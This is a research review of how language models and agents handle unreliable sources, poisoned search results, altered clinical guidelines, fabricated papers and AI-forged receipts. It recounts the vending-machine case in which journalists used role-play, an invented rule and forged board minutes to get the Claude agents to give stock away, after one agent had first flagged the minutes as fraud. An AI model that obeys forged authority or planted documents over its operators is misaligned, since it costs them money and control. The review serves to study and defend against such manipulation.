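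The size of the move barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.02 to 0.06). When the researchers asked models to rate the site first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with established reliability scores, and the moves then correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings. The models therefore misjudged many sites and applied their judgments inconsistently.

A perfect correlation would not be a sensible target. There is no reason for a model that can already answer correctly to move towards a wrong figure from any outlet, and a newspaper's general reliability may be weak evidence that it has a 40-year-old school statistic right.

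### Models told to ignore unreliable sources

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) explicitly told models to disregard untrustworthy sources. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, then had a model write about them in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one example, the encyclopedia gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in the fan fiction remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. Each document carried a web address showing its supposed source.

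The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document answers the question, and the model should say that it does not know. In the second, a reliable document contradicts an unreliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from both kinds of document. The table shows failure rates with fan fiction as the unreliable source and, in the second and third tasks, *Britannica* as the reliable one.

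| Model | Answered from fan fiction alone | Failed to give *Britannica*'s answer | Used a fan-fiction fact in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

When an encyclopedia and fan fiction contradicted each other, OpenAI's o3 almost always chose the encyclopedia, yet it used a fact from the fan fiction in nearly half of its summaries. A model has to compare sources to resolve a contradiction, but it can include facts from both in a summary without comparing them. All the models could say which sources were better when asked.

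The visible reasoning sometimes showed the same gap. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction was "not a factual source" and should be used with caution. Its summary then mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 24% of the time on pairs of real news articles with inserted contradictions. It answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, which the test counts as failures. Some of these answers described Reuters as the more trustworthy source but still did not give the Reuters version. This is still a failure, but a less harmful one than repeating a falsehood.

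### Agents in an artificial internet

The SMeL Test gives models their documents, whereas *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) lets agents search four invented internets with 77 websites and 15,476 articles in total. Shah and Ozgur assigned low credibility to 43% of the sites and high credibility to the rest. The agents did not see these ratings but could look for clues, such as whether other sites supported a claim.

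The agents searched for the answer to each of 587 questions, both under normal conditions and with a single false article at the top of the first results. They repeated each search ten times. In one example, at least four articles gave the maximum fine under a fictional law as $2.5 million. The false article gave it as $8.7 million, cited an invented study and called the true figure a common mistake.

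The false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents barely searched more, with GPT-5 averaging 6.61 searches and page views, up from 6.45. Searching more might not have been enough, because GPT-5 sometimes read several correct articles about the fine and still answered $8.7 million.

People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. They answered only 50 questions, all from one of the internets. Each question came up under both conditions, so some people may have remembered an earlier answer. Still, their scores show that the questions were answerable.

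It is less clear that the agents recognised the better sites but failed to rely on them, because Shah and Ozgur never asked the agents which sites were reliable. The false article also had the advantages of always coming first in the results and addressing the question directly, while agents often had to combine several true articles to find the answer. Moving the false article down the results, or putting an equally direct true article at the top, would help separate these effects.

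### What newer models have changed

In the 2025 SMeL results, models that reason before answering were already better than others at resolving contradictions. Some of the models Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 make much more use of track records. The swap effect in OpenAI's models rose from 6.3 points with GPT-5.4 to 100 with GPT-6 Sol. Text order also had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol, Kimi-K2.6 or Claude Opus 4.7.

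Progress has not been steady across developers, however. The swap effect in three successive 27B Qwen models was 0.7, then 4.0, then 0.0. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims, but no better at giving more weight to reliable outlets. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. Zhang and colleagues did not use the SMeL tasks, so GPT-6 Sol's perfect score does not show that it would keep fan fiction out of a summary.

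### Possible explanations

One possible cause is that developers train models to answer from whatever text they receive. This fits the first SMeL task, where most models answered from fan fiction because nothing else was available. It fits the swap experiment less well, because the track records were also part of the supplied text. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest a related cause, which is that models first learn from huge collections of documents without a record of where each one came from. They propose attaching web addresses to the documents during training, but did not test whether this helps.

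Another possibility is that the information about a source is not prominent enough when the model decides. Zhang and colleagues found that restating the facts increased the swap effect in both 27B models while irrelevant text did not, so prominence matters in these models. But prominence cannot be the whole explanation, because the rule had a larger effect than the restatement. In a separate test, adding the sources' exact scores raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 0.3 to 21.7 points but left Qwen3.8-27B's at zero.

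A model might also assess a source only when a question calls for it. Pradhan and Goley (2026) found some evidence for this in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, which tested flawed statistics. In a public health example, an analyst reported a correlation too high for the data to support. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw 96% of the time when it reviewed the claim alone. But when four sources disagreed, the flawed figure raised the analyst's share of the influence on the model's estimate from 74% to 84%.

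The result was different for a claim about customer retention with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Opus again found the flaw in isolation, but the analyst had no more influence with the falsely precise figure than without statistics (60% in both cases), so Opus had apparently discounted the figure. In a third example, about marketing, most models rarely found the flaw even in isolation, so they failed mainly because they lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

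Finally, training may give models too little feedback on whether they trusted the right source. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer maths and coding questions with help from two other models, one always right and one always wrong. The model in training could see both helpers' answers to five earlier questions, and it earned a reward for a correct final answer.

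The researchers then reversed the helpers' roles for the final question, so a model that relied on their past performance should have trusted the wrong one. When the helpers showed their reasoning, accuracy on the maths questions fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% for a Qwen model and from 86.5% to 83.8% for a Llama model. Rewarding correct answers had taught the models to judge the current answers and largely ignore who gave them.

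This shows that feedback on the final answer is not always enough, even when a source's history perfectly predicts whether it is right. But the history did not show which earlier answers were correct, so the models had to work that out before they could use it. Zhang and colleagues stated the results of the earlier checks but did not train any models. Training models on records that include such results, with and without a reward for choosing the more reliable source, would test the feedback explanation more directly.

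## Forged papers, clinical notes and company documents

Most of the experiments so far attached a name, a label or a track record to a claim. A forged document surrounds the claim with other material that looks credible. It has a familiar format, such as a discharge note or board minutes, and appears to come from someone in a position to know. Its details are also consistent, with medicines that suit the diagnosis and figures in the text that match those in the table.

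Readers have some reason to trust a consistent document, because an accurate account of real events tends not to contradict itself. But one author can make every part of an invented document agree, and language models have made this easy. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a document is genuine, though a contradiction can still be strong evidence that something is wrong. Similarly, the absence of a letterhead in the worked example remained informative after forgery became easy.

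A forger may also alter a genuine document instead of inventing one. The genre, the issuer and nearly all of the contents are then real, and a judge has to notice the one altered line.

### False advice in real discharge notes

Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this kind of alteration in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the source of the advice about cold milk. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes how two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge notes from a hospital database. The team also used a set of short invented cases and 140 social media posts containing health rumours, which physicians had picked from more than 760. Twenty models had to say whether each text contained false medical information. Mount Sinai's press release gives nine models and a million prompts, but the journal's comment on the study, reproduced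 in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

Language models accepted false claims in 31.7% of cases (50,108 of 158,000) when questions were worded neutrally, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for social media posts. More than half of the models accepted at least some of the false recommendations in the notes, such as avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests.

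The discharge notes and forum posts contained different false claims, so the gap of 37 percentage points combines the effect of the document type with how hard the claims were to recognise as false. The posts repeated rumours already in circulation, including one about rectal garlic, and models were probably trained on many rebuttals of those. For the study, physicians invented the false recommendations in the notes, so no rebuttals of them existed. Putting each false recommendation into both a discharge note and a forum post would separate the two effects. Some reports of the study, however, attribute the whole gap to style. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, for example, describes the same false claims as less convincing in the casual language of a forum.

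The models also differed greatly in how many false claims they accepted. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% overall, while the small Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones. All of these models are now old, and the trend with size suggests that current ones would accept fewer of the claims.

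A model can accept few false claims without judging them well. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none because it refused to answer almost every question. A model that called every note false would get the same score, so a fair test would also count how often a model calls unaltered notes false.

### Why most rhetorical framings did not raise acceptance

Omar and colleagues also asked about each claim in ten other ways, each based on a well-known fallacy. As they expected, the rhetoric affected the models, but it mostly made them less likely to accept the claims. Eight of the ten framings lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. Telling the model that many people supported the claim had the largest effect, cutting acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%. Only two framings raised acceptance, to 35% when a senior clinician endorsed the claim and to 34% when the prompt included a warning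 that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences.

One explanation is that models have learned which phrases tend to accompany bad advice. People who promote dubious remedies often say that many others use them, so an appeal to popularity could have a likelihood ratio below 1. Senior clinicians endorse sound advice more often than unsound advice, so their endorsement should have a ratio above 1. On this account, the models treated both phrases as evidence and moved in the right direction each time. They were still wrong to accept the clinician's claim, but the endorsement moved them by only about 3 points.

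The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the general fall in acceptance. In a neutral prompt quoted by Science-Based Medicine, the question was whether a recommendation contained "any medically incorrect information". In the prompt with the senior clinician, it was whether the model considered the statement medically correct. A model inclined to answer "no" would accept the claim in the first case and reject it in the second. This would not explain why popularity and seniority had opposite effects, unless the questions in those prompts also differed from each other.

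The clinician's endorsement raised acceptance of the false claims in discharge notes and invented cases but made no material difference for those in the social media posts. This may be because a senior doctor's approval is plausible for hospital advice but odd for a forum rumour.

### Altered clinical guidelines

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, by Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, showed 21 models a genuine and an altered version of a clinical guideline and asked which was more trustworthy. A hospital note would give a model only one version. The team wrote 500 patient cases and altered the guidelines in ten ways. The models chose the genuine version 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose it 78.2% of the time. The table shows seven of the ten alterations.

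| Alteration | Chose the genuine version |
|---|---|
| Marked as an outdated version | 93% |
| Invented citation added | 66% |
| Recommendation reversed | 60% |
| False endorsement added | 57% |
| Allergy warning removed | 54% |
| Dose changed | 52% |
| Safety warning removed | 42% |

The models were best at spotting the alteration obvious from the label, and much worse at spotting those most likely to harm a patient. They missed wrong doses nearly half the time.

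The figure of 42% is more likely to reflect the order of the versions than a preference for guidelines without safety warnings. Eleven of the 21 models scored exactly 40% on these cases. The genuine version came first in 40% of cases, so models would get this score if they saw no important difference between the versions and always chose the first. Many models favoured the first version in general. GPT-4o mini chose it 96% of the time, and explanations for wrong choices often described the two versions as equivalent.

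Order cannot explain the results for invented citations, which varied widely between models. Qwen3 235B chose the genuine guideline every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in 8% of cases and DeepSeek V3.2 in 18%. The citation evidently made the last two more likely to choose the altered guideline. In the example that Gorenshtein and colleagues print, the citation's identifier contains the word "fake".

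These models could compare the two texts line by line and notice a missing warning or a changed dose. They needed medical knowledge to decide which dose was right, because they had no way to ask the medical society that issued the guideline.

### Fake board minutes for a vending machine

Documents can also claim authority over what an agent does. In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists try an office vending machine run by its language model, Claude. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the results. The agent, Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers on the newsroom's chat system. Its instructions were to make a profit. The startup Andon Labs built the system with Anthropic, whose staff wanted to see how an agent would cope with money and human colleagues.

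The first version of Claudius refused some unsuitable requests until nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free snacks. Then Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, told it that it was breaking a nonexistent company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero.

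Anthropic replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. For a while the two agents turned down discounts and special requests. Long then produced a PDF purporting to show that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. Long also produced minutes of a board meeting that listed people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales.

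Claudius at first told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt at fraud. Seymour replied that Long should get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should accept no instructions until then. After further discussion, Seymour accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything in the machine became free again. The published messages do not show why Seymour changed its position.

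Seymour's first plan was nearly right. The supposed directors were in the same chat, so the agents could have asked them. But their confirmation would have been weak evidence, because the list of directors came from the forged minutes and these colleagues stood to get free snacks. It would have been better to ask the people at Andon Labs and Anthropic who had set up the machine, since they knew who had authority over it and had no reason to support the forgery. Claudius could also have searched the web to check whether the company was registered in Delaware, because such registrations are public.

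The agents could not have told from the document alone whether a meeting had taken place at noon that day. Minutes of a real meeting and an imaginary one can be identical, so closer reading would not have helped. Without confirmation, the sensible course was to keep the existing instructions in force, as Seymour had first decided.

It is unclear how much the documents contributed. Barry had got the same result with a chat message, although against an older model with no second agent supervising it. Nobody tested the improved version with the same claims in plain messages. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals as its record of instructions and conversations filled up, which could have happened with or without a PDF. Anthropic also said this model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use.

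### Preprints that disclosed their own invention

The vending-machine agents needed outside help to confirm a forgery. In the bixonimania experiment, researchers posted preprints about an illness that does not exist, but disclosed in the same documents that the work was invented. Chatbots still gave answers based on the preprints, as though the illness were real.

Anyone who read one of these preprints in full could have learned that the illness was made up, without medical training or outside checking. But a chatbot may not have seen the full text. It could have learned the illness's name in training, read a short extract in search results, or relied on another page that repeated the claim without the disclosure. Its mistake would then be failing to look for the original document, rather than ignoring a disclosure it had read. Giving a model the complete preprint and asking whether the illness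 exists would distinguish these two mistakes.

The disclosure also makes this forgery unusually easy to detect. A dishonest author would leave it out, and a reader would then have to check whether the authors and patients existed, or whether anyone else had described the illness. If no one else had, that would be a useful warning but not proof of forgery, since a newly discovered illness also begins with a single report.

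### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

A reviewer for a scientific conference usually has the whole paper but rarely the laboratory records behind it. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI reviewers handle fabricated papers, whereas the studies in which a reworded abstract raised scores used real ones. GPT-5 wrote papers about AI research, inventing the results and figures without running any experiments. For example, some papers exaggerated their improvements over earlier work, and others contained a proof with a hidden mistake.

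Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, scored each paper, and their average score determined whether it passed. To set the threshold, Jiang and colleagues first had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference that accepted about 32% of submissions. A minimum average of 7 would have let through roughly the same share of the real papers. The team also used a looser threshold of 6.667, above which a real paper had at least an even chance of having been accepted.

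The papers with exaggerated results did best, with 67.0% passing at the stricter threshold and 82.0% at the looser one. The thresholds differ by a single point from one of the three reviewers. At the stricter threshold, these fabricated papers were about twice as likely to pass as real submissions. One reason may be that an author who invents data can always report a clear success, while real experiments often give mixed results.

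#### Why 82% is not a settled figure

The abstract of the version published in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, instead gives acceptance rates of "up to 18%" and doesn't explain the change. The two figures add up to 100, so the new abstract may mistakenly give the share of papers that failed instead of the share that passed. The same sentence also has an error in the listing for *BadScientist* on the NeurIPS conference website, where the number is missing. Or Jiang and colleagues may have repeated the experiment with different papers or a different threshold.

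A maximum acceptance rate of 18% contradicts the preprint's detailed results. Even papers that combined all five kinds of manipulation, which aroused the most suspicion, passed 52.0% of the time at the stricter threshold and 69.0% at the looser one. The preprint's 82.0% figure describes one group of papers at the looser threshold. Neither 82.0% nor 18% should be quoted as the rate at which AI reviewers accept fabricated research.

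#### Reviewers that raised concerns and still gave accepting scores

GPT-5 read the reviewers' comments and marked those that raised concerns about the integrity of the work. At least one of the three reviewers raised such a concern for 39.5% of the papers with exaggerated results. But reviewers often gave papers they had questioned a score high enough for acceptance. o4-mini did so every time it questioned a paper with exaggerated results. Across the different kinds of manipulation, o3 did so for 26% to 52% of the papers it questioned. GPT-4.1 raised concerns so rarely, mostly in 2% to 8% of papers, that its rates of accepting questioned papers depend on a handful of cases.

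Claudius likewise identified the board minutes as a probable forgery before the agents acted on them. In both cases, the model gave the right warning, but nothing required the decision to reflect it. When a review form has separate fields for comments and a score, a reviewer can raise a concern without lowering the score. Some concerns may also have been mild, such as a remark that a result was surprisingly good, and a human reviewer might reasonably accept a paper while asking for the data. These reviewers could read the paper only once and could not obtain the data, so no later check would have followed.

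Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to state whether each paper was an AI fabrication. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the reviewers did not become more selective, as acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%. The papers in this part of the study were half real and half fabricated, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved.

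In another test, the models only had to detect fabrications and did not write a review. The table shows how often they flagged 50 fabricated and 50 real papers. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the flag rate for fabricated papers divided by the rate for real ones.

| Model | Flagged fabricated papers | Flagged real papers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 84% | 1.2 |
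| o4-mini | 64% | 74% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 12% | 2.0 |

o3 caught almost every fabrication, but its flags were nearly worthless because it also flagged most of the real papers. A flag from o4-mini was, if anything, slight evidence that a paper was real. GPT-4.1's flags were the most informative, but it missed three-quarters of the fabrications, and its ratio is based on about 12 flagged papers in one group and 6 in the other. The models had to look for AI-generated content rather than invented results. Many researchers use language models to help with writing, so some of the real papers that were flagged may have contained AI-generated prose about real research.

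All three reviewers date from 2025, and stronger models may well detect more fabrications. But if an invented table is plausible and agrees with the text, even a careful reviewer can't tell from the paper alone that the experiment never took place. The reviewer would need the raw data, the code or a repeat of the experiment.

Mistakes in reasoning, by contrast, can be detected from the paper itself. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered papers so that their results, interpretations and claims were no longer consistent with each other, then compared the reviews with those of the originals. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews from a range of automatic systems. The systems therefore missed even problems they had enough information to find.

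### Forged documents that appear to corroborate one another

Research agents that search for several pages on each part of a question have some protection against a false claim that appears on only one page. They have much less protection if the same person planted all of the pages.

*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on an open-source research agent running on OpenAI models. For each of 25 questions, the team prepared up to five documents that supported a misleading account and appeared to corroborate one another. They added these directly to real web search results, so the experiment does not show how easily someone could get such pages into a real search engine. The planted documents still had to outrank genuine pages before the agent would use them.

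The outcome was a weighted score, based on 30 claims taken from each finished report:

contamination = total weight of claims that match the planted documents ÷ total weight of all claims

A simple factual claim has a weight of 4, and a claim that frames the whole topic has a weight of 8. Suppose a report contains 20 factual claims and 10 framing claims, for a total weight of 160. If 5 of the framing claims match the planted documents, the contamination is 40 ÷ 160 = 25%, although only 17% of all claims match. The researchers chose the weights themselves and did not base them on measurements of what readers believe.

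With five planted documents, contamination averaged 26.4%. It was highest for questions about future trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%), perhaps because a comparison requires the agent to consider each alternative. These figures include any claim that matched a planted document, and misleading documents usually contain some true statements, so part of the 26.4% might have appeared in the reports anyway. Measuring how much would require a comparison with reports written without the planted documents.

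One or two planted documents had little effect when they competed with genuine web pages. Their influence grew as more of them reached the agent and seemed to confirm each other. The agent planned its research after an initial search, so a planted document that turned up early could prompt a question that the other planted documents matched best. Searching for an answer to that question then led the agent to more support for the misleading account.

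With three planted documents, contamination stayed between 13% and 16% no matter how deeply the agent researched the topic. Shallow reports mainly presented the misleading account openly as a perspective on the topic, while deeper ones stated more of it as fact, after several rounds of summarising had removed the signs of where it came from.

#### Why counting agreeing sources fails

Agreement between sources is strong evidence when they make their mistakes independently, because they will seldom make the same mistake. Suppose an agent finds five agreeing pages for 50% of true claims but for only 0.05% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000. If someone then plants five agreeing pages for 5% of false claims, the agent will find agreement for about 5.05% of false claims, and the ratio will fall to 50 ÷ 5.05, or about 10.

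| | Nobody plants pages | Pages planted for 5% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims with five agreeing pages | 50% | 50% |
| False claims with five agreeing pages | 0.05% | 5.05% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,000 | 10 |
| Probability that the claim is true, from even odds | 99.9% | 91% |

Requiring ten agreeing pages instead of five would barely help. Ten honest authors are less likely than five to all make the same mistake, but a forger who can produce five pages can produce ten. If 5% of false claims have planted support and at most half of true claims have ten agreeing pages, a true claim is at most ten times as likely as a false one to have ten agreeing pages. On a subject where someone has a strong motive to deceive, the share of false claims with planted support could be far higher than 5%, and agreement would be even weaker evidence.

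The forwarded discharge note was an easier case because a reader could see that three colleagues had sent the same text. Forged documents from one person can differ in wording, format and supposed author, so comparing them may not reveal their shared origin. To find out how many independent observations support the documents, an agent has to trace them to sources it can confirm, such as an issuer who takes responsibility for the document.

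As a simpler defence, Pan and colleagues reminded the agent of the original question each time it planned further research. On ten of the questions, this cut contamination from 38.5% to 18.3% and made the reports more useful by the team's measure. The reminder stops the agent from following the planted documents into side topics but does not help it recognise that the documents are planted, which may be why nearly half of the contamination remained.

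## Fabricated screenshots, receipts and identity documents

A screenshot is at most evidence of what a screen showed. Anyone can change the words on a web page with their own browser's built-in tools and then capture the result. The bank or shop that runs the site never sees the change. Because the image is an accurate picture of the screen, a search for altered pixels would find nothing wrong.

A vision-language model can still read the text in an image of a document, compare the layout with others it has seen, and check whether the figures agree. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, shows a generated laboratory certificate that passes a water sample even though some measurements exceed the limits listed on the same page. A model that compares the numbers can reject the conclusion without knowing how the image was made.

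An image of a water test report cannot show whether the laboratory exists or tested any water. A screenshot of a bank transfer also cannot show whether the money arrived or whether the sender later cancelled the payment.

### Documented cases, demonstrations and rates

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews public reports of synthetic images up to October 2026. Most of the well-documented deceptions are pictures of events, such as a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread as breaking news in May 2023 and coincided with a brief fall in share prices. There is less evidence on fake paperwork. Accountants' guidance explains how a realistic invoice could support payment fraud, but does not link any documented case to a particular image generator.

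Journalists have mostly shown that image generators can produce fake documents. Two Chinese news outlets used chat instructions to have a generator replace the portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* reproduced a social media user's fake flight cancellation and described other fakes, including bank transfers and medical prescriptions. These demonstrations do not show how many attempts failed or whether any bank or pharmacy would have accepted the results.

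Rates of real fraud are harder to find. Wu, Li and colleagues cite the identity-checking company Entrust, which found that digital forgeries made up 57.46% of the document fraud it detected in the year to August 2024. That figure excludes forgeries that Entrust missed, and it does not separate forgeries made with AI from those made with ordinary editing software.

Controlled tests are better evidence of whether generated receipts fool people than practitioners' own experience, because people who have been fooled by a receipt usually do not know it. Some practitioners doubt that generated receipts are a serious threat. In *Expenses fraud*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), one said that no AI-generated receipt had yet looked convincing enough to fool them.

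### One altered number in a genuine document

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could spot a small AI edit. They took 4,061 real receipts and forms and had an image generator replace one field in each, usually a price, date or telephone number. The edit typically covered 0.9% of the picture and left the rest unchanged. The test set contained 812 forged images and their 812 originals.

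The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine document. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.509 when asked whether any number had been digitally altered and how confident it was. Two specialised detectors, TruFor and DocTamper, scored higher than GPT-4o but well below their own results on conventional edits.

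A follow-up, *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), used a newer generator, GPT-Image-2, to forge more than 3,000 documents. ChannelNews reported in *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* that people identified the fakes 50.1% of the time. The table compares the specialised detectors' scores on the assumption that the follow-up also used AUC.

| Detector | Conventional edits, in its developers' tests | Edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Ideogram | Edits by GPT-Image-2 |
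|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 | 0.585 |

GPT-Image-2 also judged its own forgeries and called nearly 85% of them genuine. What this figure means depends on how often it called genuine documents genuine. If that rate was also 85%, its verdicts were no help in telling forgeries from genuine documents. If it was 99%, a verdict of "fake" would be about 15 times as likely for a forgery as for a genuine document.

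GPT-4o's score does not prove that the edits were undetectable. An altered telephone number is unlikely to contradict anything else on the page. But one of the forged forms that Wu, Zhou and colleagues print changes "2019/2020" to "2319/2920", which a careful reader should question from the text alone. The prompt did not tell GPT-4o to look for impossible dates or add up prices, and the version tested was from November 2024.

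### Receipts generated from scratch

General models did much better when the whole receipt was artificial. For *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the text of 935 receipts and a second OpenAI model turn that text into realistic photographs. They mixed these with 300 genuine receipts and asked five models to check each receipt's appearance, arithmetic and facts before deciding whether AI had made it. Thirty people rated how realistic the same images looked.

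The table includes F1, a common summary score that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Judge | Flagged generated receipts | Flagged genuine receipts | F1 | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 0.975 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 0.890 | 35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 0.685 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 0.873 | 1.1 |
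| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.204 | 7 |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | 0.852 | 6 |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.862 | 1 |

F1 is misleading here because three-quarters of the receipts were fake, so a judge that flagged every receipt would score 0.862. Grok 4 scored slightly higher by flagging almost all of them, which made its flags barely informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of the fakes, but its flags were the most informative. That result rests on only about seven false alarms.

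Arithmetic was apparently the main clue. Claude reported a wrong sum in 97.2% of the generated receipts and Gemini in 85.9%, though nobody independently marked which sums were wrong. The image generator had drawn the digits without calculating anything. Placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA" on some generated receipts may also have helped, as may the file format, since all the generated receipts were PNGs and the genuine ones were JPEGs.

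Zhang, Ren and colleagues conclude that people are better than models at seeing visual faults but worse at detecting fake receipts. Their study did not test the second point fairly. Participants spent a median of 14 seconds rating each image only on its appearance, and were not asked whether the receipt was fake. The researchers treated any realism score of 3 or less out of 5 as a judgment that the receipt was AI-generated. Including scores of 4 would have given people an F1 of 0.917, higher than Gemini's, but 30.7% of genuine receipts would have been wrongly classified as AI-generated.

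A forger can remove the main clue, incorrect arithmetic, by calculating the total first and checking that the finished image shows it. When the researchers ignored flags based only on arithmetic, Claude's F1 fell only to 0.918. But Claude had seen the wrong sums while assessing the rest of each receipt, so this score may overstate how well it would do on receipts that add up.

### Contradictions helped loan reviewers more than appearance

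Experienced people also seem to catch forgeries by comparing details. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to change the name, address and account details in 47 genuine financial documents, leaving the amounts unchanged. This produced 134 forged PDFs for three fictitious loan applicants. Three experienced reviewers each assessed one applicant's file without knowing that it contained forgeries.

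Reviewers raised a concern that reflected a real edit in only 14 of their 132 judgments (10.6%). All 14 involved mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. Reviewers also distrusted the shaded backgrounds in seven savings statements, but the originals had them too. They raised a valid concern in 9 of 23 judgments on documents with internal contradictions, and in none of the 31 judgments where the researchers found no contradiction.

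The researchers knowingly left these mismatches in, and a more careful forger would remove them. On the other hand, the reviewers earned at most $30 for assessing more than 40 documents, so lenders' own staff might look harder. The test also included no genuine applications, so it can't measure how many false alarms a closer look would cause.

Some evidence was in the files but not visible on the page. The bookmarks of some pay stubs still contained the original owner's name, and no reviewer mentioned it. A model that receives only images of the pages could not find it.

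### Who produced these results

Most of this evidence comes from researchers connected to one company, Scam.ai, which develops tools to detect document fraud. Simiao Ren, the corresponding author of *AIForge-Doc* and *GPT4o-Receipt*, uses a company address. The company's page *Access Scam.AI Research Dataset* lists *When the Forger Is the Judge* as its own group's work, and the loan study describes its authors as company employees. The company benefits commercially if lenders believe neither their staff nor general-purpose models can spot forgeries.

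This is a reason to want independent replication, but not a reason to dismiss the numbers. The group published some results that do not help its case, including Claude's 97.2% detection rate, and Scam AI offers the receipt and altered-document datasets to other researchers.

### What specialised detectors add

Older detectors look for sharp breaks in an image's fine detail around the edges of an edited area. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of AI-made documents called AIGDoc, explains that AI editing can remove these breaks. It is unclear whether detectors built for AI-generated images could replace the older ones, because researchers have rarely tested those detectors on documents.

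Finding an edit and recognising a generated image are also different tasks. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues found in *TGIF2* that methods for locating edits work when someone pastes a generated patch into a photograph, but struggle when the generator redraws the whole picture. Whole-image detectors can recognise the redrawn picture but cannot show which part changed. An expenses clerk could not tell from the detector's result alone whether an employee had used an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of a receipt or to double the total.

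Detectors may perform poorly partly because of where developers set the threshold for flagging a forgery. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on eight sets of documents and attributed most of the failures to badly set thresholds. TruFor's results on *AIForge-Doc* fit this explanation. It usually scored altered pixels higher than unaltered ones (an AUC of 0.916), but the areas it marked at the standard threshold overlapped poorly with the actual edits. A better threshold might improve these results, but choosing one requires examples of the forgeries a company will actually receive.

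Newer detectors may do better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (GuangJian Team, 2026) reports that its own detector, DeFakerOne, copes well with images from GPT-Image-2. However, *A Multi-Domain Benchmark for Detecting AI-Generated Text-Rich Images* (2026), which also included GPT-Image-2 images, found that the strongest conventional detector it tested was very sensitive to JPEG compression, which many messaging apps apply automatically.

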